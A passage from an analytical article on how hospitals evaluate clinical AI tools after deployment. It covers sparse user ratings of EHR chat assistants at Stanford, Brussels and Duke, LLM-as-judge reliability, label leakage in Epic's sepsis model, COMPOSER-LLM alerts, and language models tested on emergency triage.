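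The decision may still have been reasonable, since busy clinicians also make mistakes when they summarize hundreds of notes by hand. But Shah and colleagues do not report how many errors clinicians' own summaries contain or how often users check the chat window's answers. The training video tells users to verify answers before relying on them, and 99 of 114 survey respondents said the video had prepared them to use the tool.

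Checking would be easier if each statement linked to its source. Shah and colleagues planned to add such citations, along with warnings on uncertain answers. Duke University's health system already has a tool that provides a citation for every claim. In *Real-World Adoption, Use, and Governance of an LLM-Based Electronic Health Record Search*, Yeh, Gao and colleagues (2026) describe this tool as closely comparable to ChatEHR.

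## Voluntary feedback in Brussels and at Duke

Rating answers in ChatEHR's chat window is voluntary, and only about 5% of users ever do it. Ratings were also scarce at a university hospital in Brussels and at Duke University's health system in North Carolina. Their publications show what a hospital can learn from the few users who respond and how it might check the unrated answers.

### Ratings in Brussels fell as use grew

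*Implementation of Large Language Models in Electronic Health Records* (Griot, Vanderdonckt and Yuksel, 2025) describes a chat assistant that Cliniques universitaires Saint-Luc built into Epic. It runs Qwen3-235B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on the hospital's own $400,000 server so that patient data stay in the hospital. Users can rate each answer, pick a reason from a list and add a comment.

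In a one-month pilot, 28 senior physicians held 482 conversations with the assistant. Eighteen of them used it daily, and five gave up after trying it. They rated 47 of its 815 answers, or 5.8%. The hospital then opened the assistant to all its physicians, nurses and students. Between May 8 and October 13, 2025, 1,028 people held 14,910 conversations and rated 190 answers, less than 1% of the total.

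Griot and colleagues suggest two reasons for the fall. The pilot physicians were volunteers, so they were probably keener than most, and they knew the project team was studying them, which tends to change how people behave (the Hawthorne effect). The hospital could compare these explanations by checking whether the original 28 physicians kept rating answers after the pilot. If they stopped, being watched was probably the bigger factor.

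More than nine in ten answers in the pilot got no rating. Griot and colleagues point out that ward physicians are busy, that the software let them continue without giving a rating, and that they had little reason to rate an adequate answer. These reasons would apply at least as strongly in routine use.

The 190 ratings come to about eight a week for the whole hospital. If one answer in 500 was dangerously wrong, there would have been about 40 such answers over the five months, and at the average rate users would have rated fewer than one of them. Users would presumably report a dangerous answer more often than an ordinary one, but only if they noticed the mistake.

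Griot and colleagues recommend reviewing a sample of conversations as well. If a clinician had read five randomly chosen answers a day, the hospital would have had about 800 judgments over the same period, four times the number of ratings. The sample would also have included answers that nobody felt strongly about.

### What the 47 pilot ratings contained

The paper prints every rating from the pilot, with the comments translated from French. Omission was the most common reason for a negative rating. One physician noticed that the assistant seemed to have imaging reports but no pathology reports. The hospital's data interface had not indexed the pathology reports correctly. Stanford's automated check of summaries would have missed this because it can't detect omissions.

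Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were a poor guide to accuracy. One user gave a thumbs up to an answer that misreported an eye operation, but complained about the mistake in the comment. Another praised an answer as accurate, then explained that one of its suggestions was wrong for a patient taking tamoxifen. A third called the system "amazing" but gave a thumbs down because it had no access to the patient's cancer history. The only reported hallucination was a statement that doctors were considering palliative care, which was true but not recorded in the notes.

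The comments are therefore more useful than the count of thumbs, but only 18 of the 47 ratings included a comment. Nobody rated any of the 73 conversations in which physicians asked for help writing notes. This gap is worrying because mistakes in those drafts can end up in the patient's record.

### Duke tested quality before relying on users

Scout, the Duke tool that cites a source for every claim, answers a question by searching one patient's record. In *A Randomized Controlled Trial and Pilot of Scout*, Gao, Balu and colleagues (2026) report a trial in which 20 clinicians and other staff from seven specialties each completed ten realistic chart-review cases, five with Scout and five with the EHR alone, in random order. Senior physicians scored the results without knowing which method had produced them.

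Scout cut the average time per case from 9.7 minutes to 6.0, including the time participants spent checking its work. On a scale of 0 to 10, completeness was 0.84 points higher with Scout. Accuracy and relevance were about the same, and the trial ruled out a loss of more than half a point on either.

Yet participants rated their own performance almost five points lower, on a 100-point scale, when they used Scout. Gao and colleagues suggest that people feel surer of information they have found themselves. A hospital that had only asked users how well they had done would have wrongly concluded that Scout made their performance worse.

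The trial was small, and the physician who scored each specialty's cases had also written them. It also provides little evidence about rare errors. If Scout made a serious mistake in one case in a hundred, there was a 37% chance that none of the 100 Scout cases would contain one.

In a pilot that overlapped with the trial, 213 users sent Scout 6,641 requests and rated 277 of the answers (4.2%). About 62% of the ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Gao and colleagues note that people also used low ratings to report faults, so the average rating reflects both satisfaction and bug reports.

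### Citations, logs and error reports

Scout became available to 8,306 physicians and other practitioners on July 9, 2026. Yeh and colleagues report that 2,635 people had used it for 80,465 tasks by August 6. They also describe how Duke looks for faults.

Clicking a citation opens the note or result behind the claim, which makes checking quick enough to do between patients. But the citation doesn't show what the answer left out, and a genuine source can still be misread.

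Users can save a prompt and run it again on other patients. Duke gives each saved prompt an identifier and logs every run, with the response, citations, cost, response time and any feedback. If a user reports a fault in a prompt, the team can look up who else has used it and review the answers they received, which could number in the hundreds. The team can also retest the prompt when the underlying model changes.

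Yeh and colleagues describe two faults in detail. In April 2026, clinicians testing a prompt for discharge summaries found that the model sometimes misread doses written in prose and added them up incorrectly. The totals looked plausible, and only reviewers who knew how clinicians write such notes could spot the error. Duke instructed the model to copy medication details word for word and not to calculate doses, first in that prompt and later in all of Scout.

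In May, the development team found that Scout could write an answer without evidence if a search failed partway through. The software checked for evidence only once, too early to catch this, so the team moved the check to just before Scout writes the answer.

People deliberately testing the tool found both faults. Ordinary users would have struggled to recognize either from a single answer. The search failure prompted Duke to add a structured error-reporting form inside Scout, because email and other informal channels had become too slow. Yeh and colleagues acknowledge that they lack a complete record of incidents, so it is unclear how many faults the form has caught.

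### More review for prompts with more users

Duke asks for more evidence as a saved prompt spreads:

| Users | What Duke requires |
|---|---|
| One | The user checks every output |
| About 1 to 5 | More than 85% success on accuracy, completeness and relevance, across at least five patients |
| About 6 to 20 | At least 30 test runs, which also cover safety; training material; central review |
| Everyone eligible | Formal approval, then continuing automated checks and audits |

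By August 2026, users had saved 752 prompts and run them 15,322 times. Two prompts had approval for general use.

This is a sensible way to ration reviewers' time, although Yeh and colleagues say that nobody has independently validated the thresholds. The five-patient test is weak because, if each case is scored as pass or fail, a prompt that fails on one patient in four would still pass all five cases 24% of the time.

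The number of users is also only a rough measure of risk. One physician might run a private prompt about blood thinners on hundreds of patients, while 50 colleagues share a prompt that lists past appointments. Duke could add a second trigger for review, based on the number of runs or whether the prompt deals with drug doses.

### Predicting which answers clinicians will reject

One way to make up for missing ratings is to learn from the few that exist. In *Deployment-Centered Evaluation*, Unell, Fuentes and colleagues (2026) tried to predict whether a user would give an answer a thumbs down before the model had written it. They do not name the system, but the team is mostly from Stanford and the details match ChatEHR's chat window. Between September 2025 and April 2026, users rated 1,196 of 74,729 interactions (1.6%). After removing follow-up questions, incomplete entries and deliberate tests,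 the team had 878 rated queries, a third of which had received a thumbs down.

The predictor is a logistic regression, a statistical model that turns inputs into a probability. Its inputs are the user's profession and department, the language model that will answer, and a numerical representation of the query's meaning. The team trained it on the first eight weeks of ratings and used the next four to choose the inputs and settings. They then tested it on 19 later weeks, adding each week's ratings to the training data before predicting the next week's.

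The predictor had an AUROC of 0.72, which means that, given one rejected and one accepted query, it would assign the higher risk to the rejected one 72% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Without the query's text, it scored 0.715, so almost all of its accuracy came from information about who was asking and which model would answer.

Users rejected 47% of rated answers from GPT-4o mini and 26% of those from GPT-4.1 mini. In cardiology, physicians rejected 9 of 10 answers, while nurse practitioners rejected 1 of 40. Unell and colleagues suggest that the physicians expected more clinical detail. With so few ratings, one or two demanding people could also explain the difference.

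How useful the predictions are depends on the cutoff. At a strict cutoff, the predictor flagged 25 of the 427 test queries, and users had rejected the answers to 22 of those. That is accurate enough to justify an extra check on the flagged answers, but it missed 146 other rejections. At the most sensitive cutoff, it caught 167 of the 168 rejections but flagged 415 queries, so checking the flagged answers would be almost as much work as checking all of them.

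The predictor also learns only from people who give ratings. Residents used the system often but seldom rated it, while nurses rated it more than most. Nobody knows whether the predictions hold for the unrated interactions, which make up more than 98% of the total. The predictor learns which answers clinicians reject, and these are not always the wrong ones. If a physician accepts a fluent but false summary, the predictor learns to treat that kind of query as safe.

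### Using a language model as judge

The other substitute for voluntary feedback is to have a second language model grade the answers, as Stanford does for summaries. This model, called a judge, can grade every answer, including those given to users who never click thumbs up or down. Two reviews from 2026 examined how well such judges agree with clinicians.

*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) covered 134 studies and compared agreement rates in 13 of them. In those 13, the model judges agreed with experts between 66% and 96% of the time, with a median of 83%. Raw agreement can mislead when errors are rare, because a judge that approves everything also scores well. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement expected by chance, with 1 meaning perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance. Across ten studies, kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88. One study had 80% raw agreement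 but a kappa of 0.59.

Agreement between LLM judges and human reviewers depends heavily on the task. Li, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework*, reviewed 49 studies and found agreement of 0.82 to 0.93 on structured documentation but 0.47 to 0.71 on complex reasoning. Physicians often agreed with one another no better on the harder tasks, so part of the gap reflects differences of opinion. *Same Verdict, Different Reasons* (2026) calls it an open question whether a judge can match skilled clinicians in deciding if a free-text answer is complete, which matters because omissions were the main complaint in Brussels.

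Reviewers at Duke checked by hand how GPT-4.1 had judged 187 claims that Scout made about five patients. They agreed that all 170 claims it passed were supported, but found that the record also supported 11 of the 17 it flagged. GPT-4.1 worked well as a first screen, but its error count was almost three times the number the reviewers confirmed. If Stanford's checker wrongly flags claims at a similar rate, its 2.33 unsupported claims per summary would fall to about 0.8. This is only a rough indication, because Stanford used a different judge and checked longer passages.

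### Whether the judge has the same blind spots

Li, Akhtar and colleagues object that a judge and an assistant from the same model family share training data and therefore gaps in knowledge. If both have learned that a drug is safe in kidney failure when it isn't, the assistant will recommend it and the judge will approve. They argue that agreement figures cannot show whether the judge is accurate or has the same gaps as the assistant.

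The objection goes too far when the judge is compared with clinicians, who can catch an error that both models miss. But that comparison requires enough clinicians and enough difficult cases. Thirteen of the 49 studies involved no human experts, and the rest had a median of three. The objection is strongest when a hospital validates a judge once, on easy cases, and then trusts it for years.

Duke could have this problem too, because Scout also runs on GPT models. The 170 correctly approved claims show no sign of it, but a sample that size can't rule out that the judge misses errors in nearly 2% of the claims it passes. Shared training probably matters less for Duke's task than for clinical advice. The judge can check the record to see whether a potassium result was 3.5 or 5.0, but it may have to rely on its training to decide whether a dose is safe.

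Li, Akhtar and colleagues recommend using a judge from a different model family, and a panel of judges from several families for riskier uses. This should help, but models from different companies are trained on much of the same medical literature.

Giving the judge better evidence may matter as much as changing the model. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) describes an experiment with 416 runs in which researchers had planted errors in the work of AI agents using a simulated EHR. Six judge models that were given only the final answer could not detect errors that left it unchanged, such as a skipped laboratory check, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Judges combined with a rule-based checker that used the full record detected 97% of the planted errors. A hospital can give a judge this evidence only if it keeps complete logs rather than just the answers.

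### What silence can mean

A clinician who never rates an answer may be satisfied, too busy, resigned to the tool's faults or no longer using it. Griot and colleagues suggest recording indirect signals, such as the time until the next question. On its own, that signal is ambiguous, because a quick follow-up might mean that the first answer was useful or that it missed the point. The hospital would have to combine it with other log data:

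| Possible reason for silence | What the logs would probably show |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction | The user opens some citations, uses the answer and returns with similar requests |
| Haste | The user copies the text within seconds and opens no sources |
| Resignation | The user rewords the same question, then searches the chart by hand; over time, they ask only simple questions |
| Disuse | Sessions become rare or stop, while the user still sees patients |

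These patterns are hypotheses that a hospital should test by asking a few users from each group. An experienced physician may copy a correct answer quickly because they already know the patient. Satisfaction in the logs isn't evidence of accuracy, so someone still has to check a random sample of answers against the record.

Duke's logs already contain some of these signals. About 27% of Scout tasks used a prompt that someone had typed word for word for more than one patient, and 19% used a saved prompt. People rarely reuse a prompt that has disappointed them, so this reuse probably reflects satisfaction.

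Disuse is the easiest to measure. Use of a tool can fall substantially even when the remaining users are happy with it, as later happened in an emergency department. Of 833 people with early access to Scout, 126 never opened it. Among early users whom Duke could follow for long enough, 60% used it in the month after they started and 46% in the sixth month. Some of the others may have changed jobs or rotated to wards where they needed it less. Duke could compare Scout's logs with ordinary EHR activity to find people who had stopped using Scout but were still reviewing charts, and ask them why.

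## Sepsis alerts: when test results held in live use and when they did not

A hospital can compare every sepsis alert with what later happened to the patient, whereas to check a chat assistant it has to wait for users' ratings or read the answers itself. Sepsis is a reaction to infection in which the body damages its own organs. It contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Early antibiotics and fluids improve survival, but the first signs, such as fever, a fast pulse or confusion, fit many other illnesses.

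An early alert is a form of triage because it picks out which patients someone should examine now. Stanford's surgical screen runs the day before an operation, whereas a sepsis model recalculates its score every 15 to 60 minutes. Timing therefore matters as much as accuracy. An alert that comes after a doctor has ordered antibiotics may be correct, but it gives the doctor no new information.

The reference standard also misses patients with sepsis whom nobody treats, as Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) point out in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Researchers usually find sepsis cases with an automatic rule that requires both organ damage and a suspected infection, and the rule counts an infection as suspected only if a clinician ordered cultures and antibiotics.

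### The Epic Sepsis Model

Epic released its first sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. The model is a form of logistic regression, not a language model, and it produces scores from 0 to 100. One of its inputs is whether the patient has received antibiotics. The University of Michigan's hospital set the alert threshold at a score of 6.

Epic reported an AUROC (the chance that the model ranks a patient with sepsis above one without it) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and others measured an AUROC of 0.63 on more than 38,000 Michigan hospital stays in an external validation published in JAMA Internal Medicine in 2021 (University of Michigan, *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*).

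Tech Brew (2021) described the model as correct 63% of the time, but that figure is its AUROC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk. The model was right in 12% of its alerts. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays and missed 67% of the patients with sepsis. In 183 of the flagged stays, about one in 38, the patient had sepsis and had not received timely antibiotics, so the alert might have sped up treatment.

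Singh gave two reasons why Epic's figures differed from Michigan's. Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and had dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. He added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, but used a different definition. This understates the problem, because a model trained to predict when doctors will act is poorly suited to warning them beforehand.

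### How a model can score well by following the doctors

Here is an invented case, with a model that uses antibiotic orders as an input and fires at a score of 6:

| Time | What happens | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 8:00 | A woman arrives with a fever and a fast pulse | 4 |
| 8:40 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures, a lactate test and antibiotics | 4 |
| 9:00 | The model recalculates, now with the antibiotic order, and fires an alert | 8 |
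| 9:30 | Blood tests show kidney damage, so she now meets the criteria for sepsis | 8 |

A standard evaluation includes every score from before 9:30, so it counts the alert as a correct prediction made half an hour ahead, even though the doctor had acted 20 minutes before the alert. Researchers call this label leakage because the model's inputs contain information about the answer.

*Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) covered 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 3,766 of them with sepsis. In 85% of the sepsis cases, a clinician had ordered antibiotics, fluids, cultures or a lactate test before the patient met the sepsis criteria. A rule that flagged every patient with such an order would therefore have had a sensitivity of 85%, but it would never have flagged a patient before clinicians acted.

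To see how much the Epic model depended on late information, Kamran and colleagues scored it three times, counting fewer predictions each time:

| Predictions counted | AUROC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Also before the first order for tests or treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

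In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, the same share as among all patients, so flagging people at random would have worked as well. When the team tested the four kinds of order one at a time, excluding predictions made after a blood culture order had the largest effect. It lowered the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.53, perhaps because doctors order cultures when they strongly suspect sepsis. Senior author Jenna Wiens says in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’* (2024) that the team suspects some of the model's data encode clinicians' suspicion, "perhaps unintentionally".

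Leakage is probably not the whole explanation, because earlier predictions are also harder to make. At the time of the first order, patients with sepsis had a median of 22 clinical orders in their records, compared with 79 when they met the criteria. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but no orders. Its AUROC still fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, which is more than half of the Epic model's 0.15 drop.

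The method may also have slightly understated the model's performance, because it used each patient's highest score in the period counted. Patients with sepsis typically met the criteria about five hours after admission, and most had orders before that, while patients without sepsis could stay for days and had many more opportunities to reach a high score by chance. This could explain why the AUROC was below 0.5, the level of guessing.

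An alert that adds no information can still work as a reminder. In a trial at MetroHealth, a health system in Cleveland, emergency patients whose clinicians could see Epic's alerts received antibiotics sooner and spent more days alive and out of hospital than patients who got usual care. But Kamran and colleagues cite another study that found no improvement in time to antibiotics. The benefit of a reminder presumably depends on how quickly the hospital was already treating sepsis.

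### What Epic changed

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic recommended in company documents that each hospital train the model on its own data before clinical use, and it adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset. The new version replaced the regression formula with gradient-boosted trees, which combine many small decision trees. Wong and colleagues say the new version addressed earlier concerns about the method. They list the use of antibiotics as an input among the likely causes of the first version's poor results.

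Wong and colleagues tested the new version of Epic's sepsis model on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had tuned it on local data. Its AUROC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, close to Epic's own figures of 0.83 to 0.86. The first version scored 0.65 to 0.84 at the same sites. When the researchers counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the new version's AUROC fell by no more than 0.03 at any site.

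The new version seems to have largely fixed the leakage, but most alerts are still false. When each hospital's threshold was set to catch 60% of cases, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. The threshold needed to do this ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many patients or overload its nurses with alerts.

The 60% sensitivity also excludes patients who met the sepsis criteria within an hour of arrival and had no blood count yet, because Epic advises against using the model's scores for them. These patients made up 30% of the sepsis cases at Michigan. If they are counted as missed, the sensitivity there was about 42% (0.60 × 0.70).

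By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 health care organizations still used the old one.

### COMPOSER-LLM at UC San Diego

*Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that adds a language model to an older sepsis score, COMPOSER. A neural network produces this score by estimating the risk of sepsis within four hours from vital signs, laboratory results, medications and other coded data. Shashikumar, Wardi and colleagues designed it to mark unfamiliar cases as indeterminate instead of predicting their risk (*Artificial intelligence sepsis prediction algorithm learns to say “I don’t know”*, 2021).

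The system recalculates the score each hour. It fires an alert immediately if the score is above 0.75 and does nothing if it is below 0.5. For scores in between, where false alarms are common, it queries Mixtral 8x7B, an open-source language model that runs inside the hospital's secure cloud.

Software retrieves the most relevant passages from the patient's notes, and the language model judges from them whether each of about 50 signs is present, such as low blood pressure or a positive flu test. It does this three times, and the system uses the majority answer. A probability formula then uses the signs to rank severe sepsis and 18 conditions that can resemble it, such as heart failure, pancreatitis and alcohol withdrawal. The system fires an alert only if severe sepsis is among the top five and the language model has also found a suspicion of bacterial infection in the notes.

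The language model extracts facts, and the formula makes the diagnosis. When the team instead asked the model whether the patient had sepsis, the system's sensitivity on past cases fell to 34%.

The researchers tested the full system on past emergency visits from October to December 2023, and then on 754 new visits in May and June 2024:

| | Past cases, score alone | Past cases, with language model | New cases, score alone | New cases, with language model |
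|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 72.9% | 72.1% | 70.8% | 70.8% |
| Positive predictive value | 22.6% | 52.9% | 25.1% | 58.2% |
| False alarms per patient-hour | 0.037 | 0.0087 | 0.034 | 0.0086 |

On new cases, the language model cut false alarms by about three-quarters without reducing sensitivity. In a unit with 20 such patients, that would mean about four false alarms a day instead of 16. The results were also similar in the two periods. However, the new cases included only 139 patients with sepsis, so the true sensitivity could be from about 63% to 78%.

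The study included only patients who had scored above 0.5 at least once, so patients with sepsis whose scores stayed lower did not count as misses. If there were any such patients, sensitivity among all emergency patients must be lower than 71%.

The rule for counting false alarms was lenient as well. An alert counted as correct if the patient had sepsis and it was among the top five conditions, but as false only if the patient did not have sepsis and it ranked first. If sepsis ranked third for a patient without it, the system would still alert the nurse, but the study would not record a false alarm. A simpler version of the tool, which estimated the likelihood of sepsis without ranking other illnesses, had a positive predictive value of 36% on new cases. The language model probably does reduce false alarms, but perhaps by less than the table suggests.

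### Rereading 50 false alarms

Two physicians from the research team read the charts of 50 patients with false alarms and agreed that 31 (62%) had a suspected bacterial infection at the time of the alert. Shashikumar and colleagues conclude that most of these patients would have benefited from the alert.

According to the paper's abstract, 62% "had bacterial infections". The review doesn't support a claim that strong, because the physicians were asked about suspected rather than confirmed infection. If the suspicion was already in the chart, someone on the treating team may have recorded it, in which case the alert repeated the team's own concern. In the middle band of scores, the tool fires only if there is already such a suspicion.

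COMPOSER-LLM has some protection against leakage because it makes no predictions once a patient has received antibiotics. But doctors may already have ordered the antibiotics, or written "possible sepsis" in a note, before the first dose. The tool's positive predictive value on new cases was 58% overall, but 81% among patients for whom clinicians had already ordered cultures and antibiotics. Shashikumar and colleagues do not report its accuracy before the first such order, a test that the first Epic model failed.

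### Why the two results differed

COMPOSER-LLM's results stayed the same from one period to the next, but the language model can't be the reason, because the older score was just as steady without it. The language model may be why there were fewer false alarms.

The San Diego team's tool had a much easier test to pass than Epic's first model. Epic built its model on data from three organizations, and Michigan, which was not one of them, tested it with a different definition of sepsis. The San Diego team tested its tool in the same two emergency departments a few months later, with the same definition. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* found that another model's accuracy and warning time varied substantially when only the definition changed.

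The patients also differed. Epic's model scored people throughout their hospital stay, including those who developed sepsis on a ward, while COMPOSER-LLM covered only the emergency department. Wong and colleagues found that Epic's second version did better at sites where more sepsis cases began in the emergency department, and they suggest that hospital-acquired sepsis is harder to predict.

Two tools are too few to show how much each of these differences contributed. Epic's second version can't separate their effects either, because the company changed the type of model, the sepsis definition and the local tuning together, and Wong and colleagues had no untuned copy for comparison. A silent run of COMPOSER-LLM at an unrelated hospital, scored before and after the first clinical order, would be more informative than further testing in San Diego.

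The San Diego team also ran the tool in silent mode, so the alerts could not influence the data. At Stanford, physicians saw SCM Navigator's labels and also supplied the reference standard. Specificity there was lower in live use than in testing.

### When an alert changes the outcome

Once clinicians can see an alert, they may prevent the event it predicts. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026), in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, explain why this makes a good tool look bad. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 patients will deteriorate without extra treatment. A model flags 150 patients, including 80 of the 100, and treatment prompted by the alerts saves half of those 80:

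| | Alerts hidden | Alerts shown |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, deteriorated | 80 | 40 |
| Flagged, did not deteriorate | 70 | 110 |
| Not flagged, deteriorated | 20 | 20 |
| Not flagged, did not deteriorate | 830 | 830 |
| Sensitivity | 80/100 = 0.80 | 40/60 = 0.67 |
| Positive predictive value | 80/150 = 0.53 | 40/150 = 0.27 |
| Negative predictive value | 830/850 = 0.98 | 830/850 = 0.98 |

The model is the same in both columns. A monitoring team that saw only the second column might retrain the model or switch it off, and the 40 patients it had been helping would then deteriorate. The negative predictive value stays the same because the alerts don't affect the care of unflagged patients.

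Sepsis alerts can also distort the data in the opposite direction. If an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, the patient then meets half of the definition of sepsis, which makes the alert look more accurate than it was. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results. They found no change in sepsis rates after the new version launched, but this is only partly reassuring, because the hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version and the two distortions could cancel out in the overall rate.

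Ansari and colleagues warn that adding treatment to the model's inputs can worsen the problem it is meant to solve. Sicker patients get more treatment, so the model learns to raise its risk estimate just when treatment is lowering the real risk.

They propose estimating how many events the tool prevented and adding them back. In the example, the corrected positive predictive value is (40 + 40)/150, or 0.53. This worked well in simulations, but it requires a sound estimate of how much the treatment helps. It also handles only one prediction per patient, so it can't be used for a sepsis model that produces a new score every 15 minutes.

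The most direct solution is to withhold alerts from a random sample of patients, which becomes harder to justify once clinicians rely on the alerts. A hospital could reasonably try this before a full launch with patients in COMPOSER-LLM's middle band of scores, where the benefit of an alert is least certain. Patients with scores above 0.75 would still get alerts.

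## Emergency department triage: tests on past records and live pilots

Sepsis alerts cover one illness, but a triage nurse in an emergency department has to rank everyone who arrives by urgency, from sprained ankles to heart attacks, in a few minutes and usually before any test results are available. The EU's AI Act lists emergency triage among its high-risk uses of AI. Researchers have tested language models on hundreds of thousands of past emergency visits but have published very few live trials.

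### The Emergency Severity Index and weighted kappa

Many emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), which has five levels. The clinician at triage considers how ill the patient seems and how many tests and treatments they will probably need. *Assessing acuity in pediatric emergency department triage* (Narang, Addo and colleagues, 2026) gives the share of visits at each level in two Californian children's hospitals. Hong Kong's public hospitals use a similar scale, and *Multi-Evidence Clinical Reasoning With Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Emergency Triage* (Wong and Wong, 2026) lists the scale's target waiting times.

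| Level | ESI name | Share of children's visits in California | Target wait at the matching Hong Kong level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Immediate | 2.3% | None |
| 2 | Emergent | 18.4% | 10 minutes |
| 3 | Urgent | 38.9% | 30 minutes |
| 4 | Less urgent | 35.3% | 120 minutes |
| 5 | Non-urgent | 5.0% | 180 minutes |

Most patients fall into levels 3 and 4, where a difference of one level can mean an extra hour and a half in the waiting room.

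Most studies score a tool by comparing its level with the one on record. Exact agreement is a crude measure for this, since it treats a 3 instead of a 2 as no better than a 5 instead of a 1. Weighted kappa, a variant of Cohen's kappa, usually penalizes each disagreement by the square of its size: 1 point for one level, 4 for two and 16 for four. It then compares the total with the penalty that unrelated ratings would produce:

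weighted kappa = 1 − (observed penalty / penalty expected by chance)

Suppose a nurse puts 20 patients in level 2, 50 in level 3 and 30 in level 4. One tool puts all 100 in level 3. Another matches the nurse for half the patients at each level and rates the other half one level too urgent. Both tools agree with the nurse on 50 patients and miss by one level on the other 50. But the first tool has a quadratic-weighted kappa of 0, because it gives every patient the same rating, while the second has a kappa of 0.66.

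A serious drawback of weighted kappa for triage is that it penalizes under-triage and over-triage equally. A tool's score drops as much for sending a patient with a heart attack to the waiting room as for sending one with a sprained ankle to the resuscitation bay.

### Seven models in Thessaloniki

Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues (2026), in *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?*, tested seven general-purpose models on 39,375 visits made between June 2024 and July 2025 to a university hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. Physicians do the triage there, and 25 of them had assigned the triage levels for these visits. Every model got the same prompt and an English summary of each case, with the patient's age, symptoms and any recorded vital signs.

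| Model | Weighted kappa | Exact agreement | Average excess urgency, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 0.467 | 59.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 0.465 | 43.6% | 0.38 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.402 | 48.0% | 0.46 |
| Qwen 3 | 0.304 | 36.7% | 0.67 |
| Grok 4.0 | 0.261 | 34.2% | 0.74 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 0.258 | 39.5% | 0.26 |
| GPT-5 Instant | 0.176 | 40.1% | 0.15 |

Nedos and colleagues describe DeepSeek's kappa as moderate agreement. Gemini matched the physicians' triage level much less often but had almost the same kappa, presumably because more of its misses were by a single level.

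The paper's abstract reports a best accuracy of 61.7% and the same kappa for Claude and DeepSeek. The detailed results contradict both statements, and in a comparison on matched patients, Claude's kappa was 0.074 lower than DeepSeek's.

DeepSeek also produced the most unusable answers. Nedos and colleagues excluded answers that broke the required format or named clinics that don't exist, and these made up 9.6% of DeepSeek's total. In a working department, someone would have to triage those patients by hand. Counting the excluded answers as misses lowers DeepSeek's exact agreement from 59% to 54%.

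On average, all seven models rated patients as more urgent than the physicians did. The prompt also asked whether each patient needed admission, and some models would have sent sick people home. GPT-5 Instant identified fewer than a quarter of the patients whom physicians had admitted. Claude did best, with sensitivity and specificity both around 75%.

Claude was also good at choosing the right clinic for eye problems and for children. It was poor at identifying patients who needed the shock room, which takes the most severely ill. The physicians had an advantage here because they could look at the patient and measure anything they wanted, while some of the written records lacked vital signs.

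These were 2025 models with one untuned prompt, so newer models or better prompts may well do better.

### Which of two children is sicker

Narang and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini a simpler task. They took 228,104 visits to the two children's hospitals between 2014 and 2025, paired children with different ESI levels and asked the model which child in each pair was sicker. It picked the child with the more urgent level in 73% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing.

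This is a reasonable way to test models because triage decides which patients are seen first. Hospitals use five levels largely because nurses can't keep re-ranking a full waiting room. Narang and colleagues suggest that a model could re-rank patients in the background as new vital signs come in.

The model ranked 96% of pairs correctly when one child was at level 1 and the other at level 5. Its accuracy was only 65% for pairs at levels 3 and 4, which made up half of all pairs, and 61% for pairs at levels 1 and 2. The test also excluded pairs at the same level. These are probably the hardest to rank, and would make up about 31% of random pairs in a waiting room with this mix of patients.

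*Use of a Large Language Model to Assess Clinical Acuity of Adults* (Williams, Zack and colleagues, 2024), the same university's earlier study of adults, reported 89% accuracy on 10,000 pairs. Narang and colleagues attribute the lower score for children to there being less pediatric material in the models' training data. The gap may also come partly from which levels the researchers paired. If all ten combinations of levels had been equally common in the children's study, GPT-5-mini would have scored about 81%.

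Both studies used notes that emergency clinicians wrote after triage. Narang and colleagues kept only the sections closest to what a triage nurse would know, such as the main complaint and the first vital signs. But those sections may still reflect a doctor's suspicions, much as antibiotic orders did in Epic's first sepsis model.

### Why the recorded level is a weak standard

These scores measure agreement with the triage level the clinician assigned at the time. Wong and Wong cite studies in which mis-triage affected up to a third of patients, so a model's correct answer can be scored as an error. This happened to SCM Navigator when physicians rejected its correct flags.

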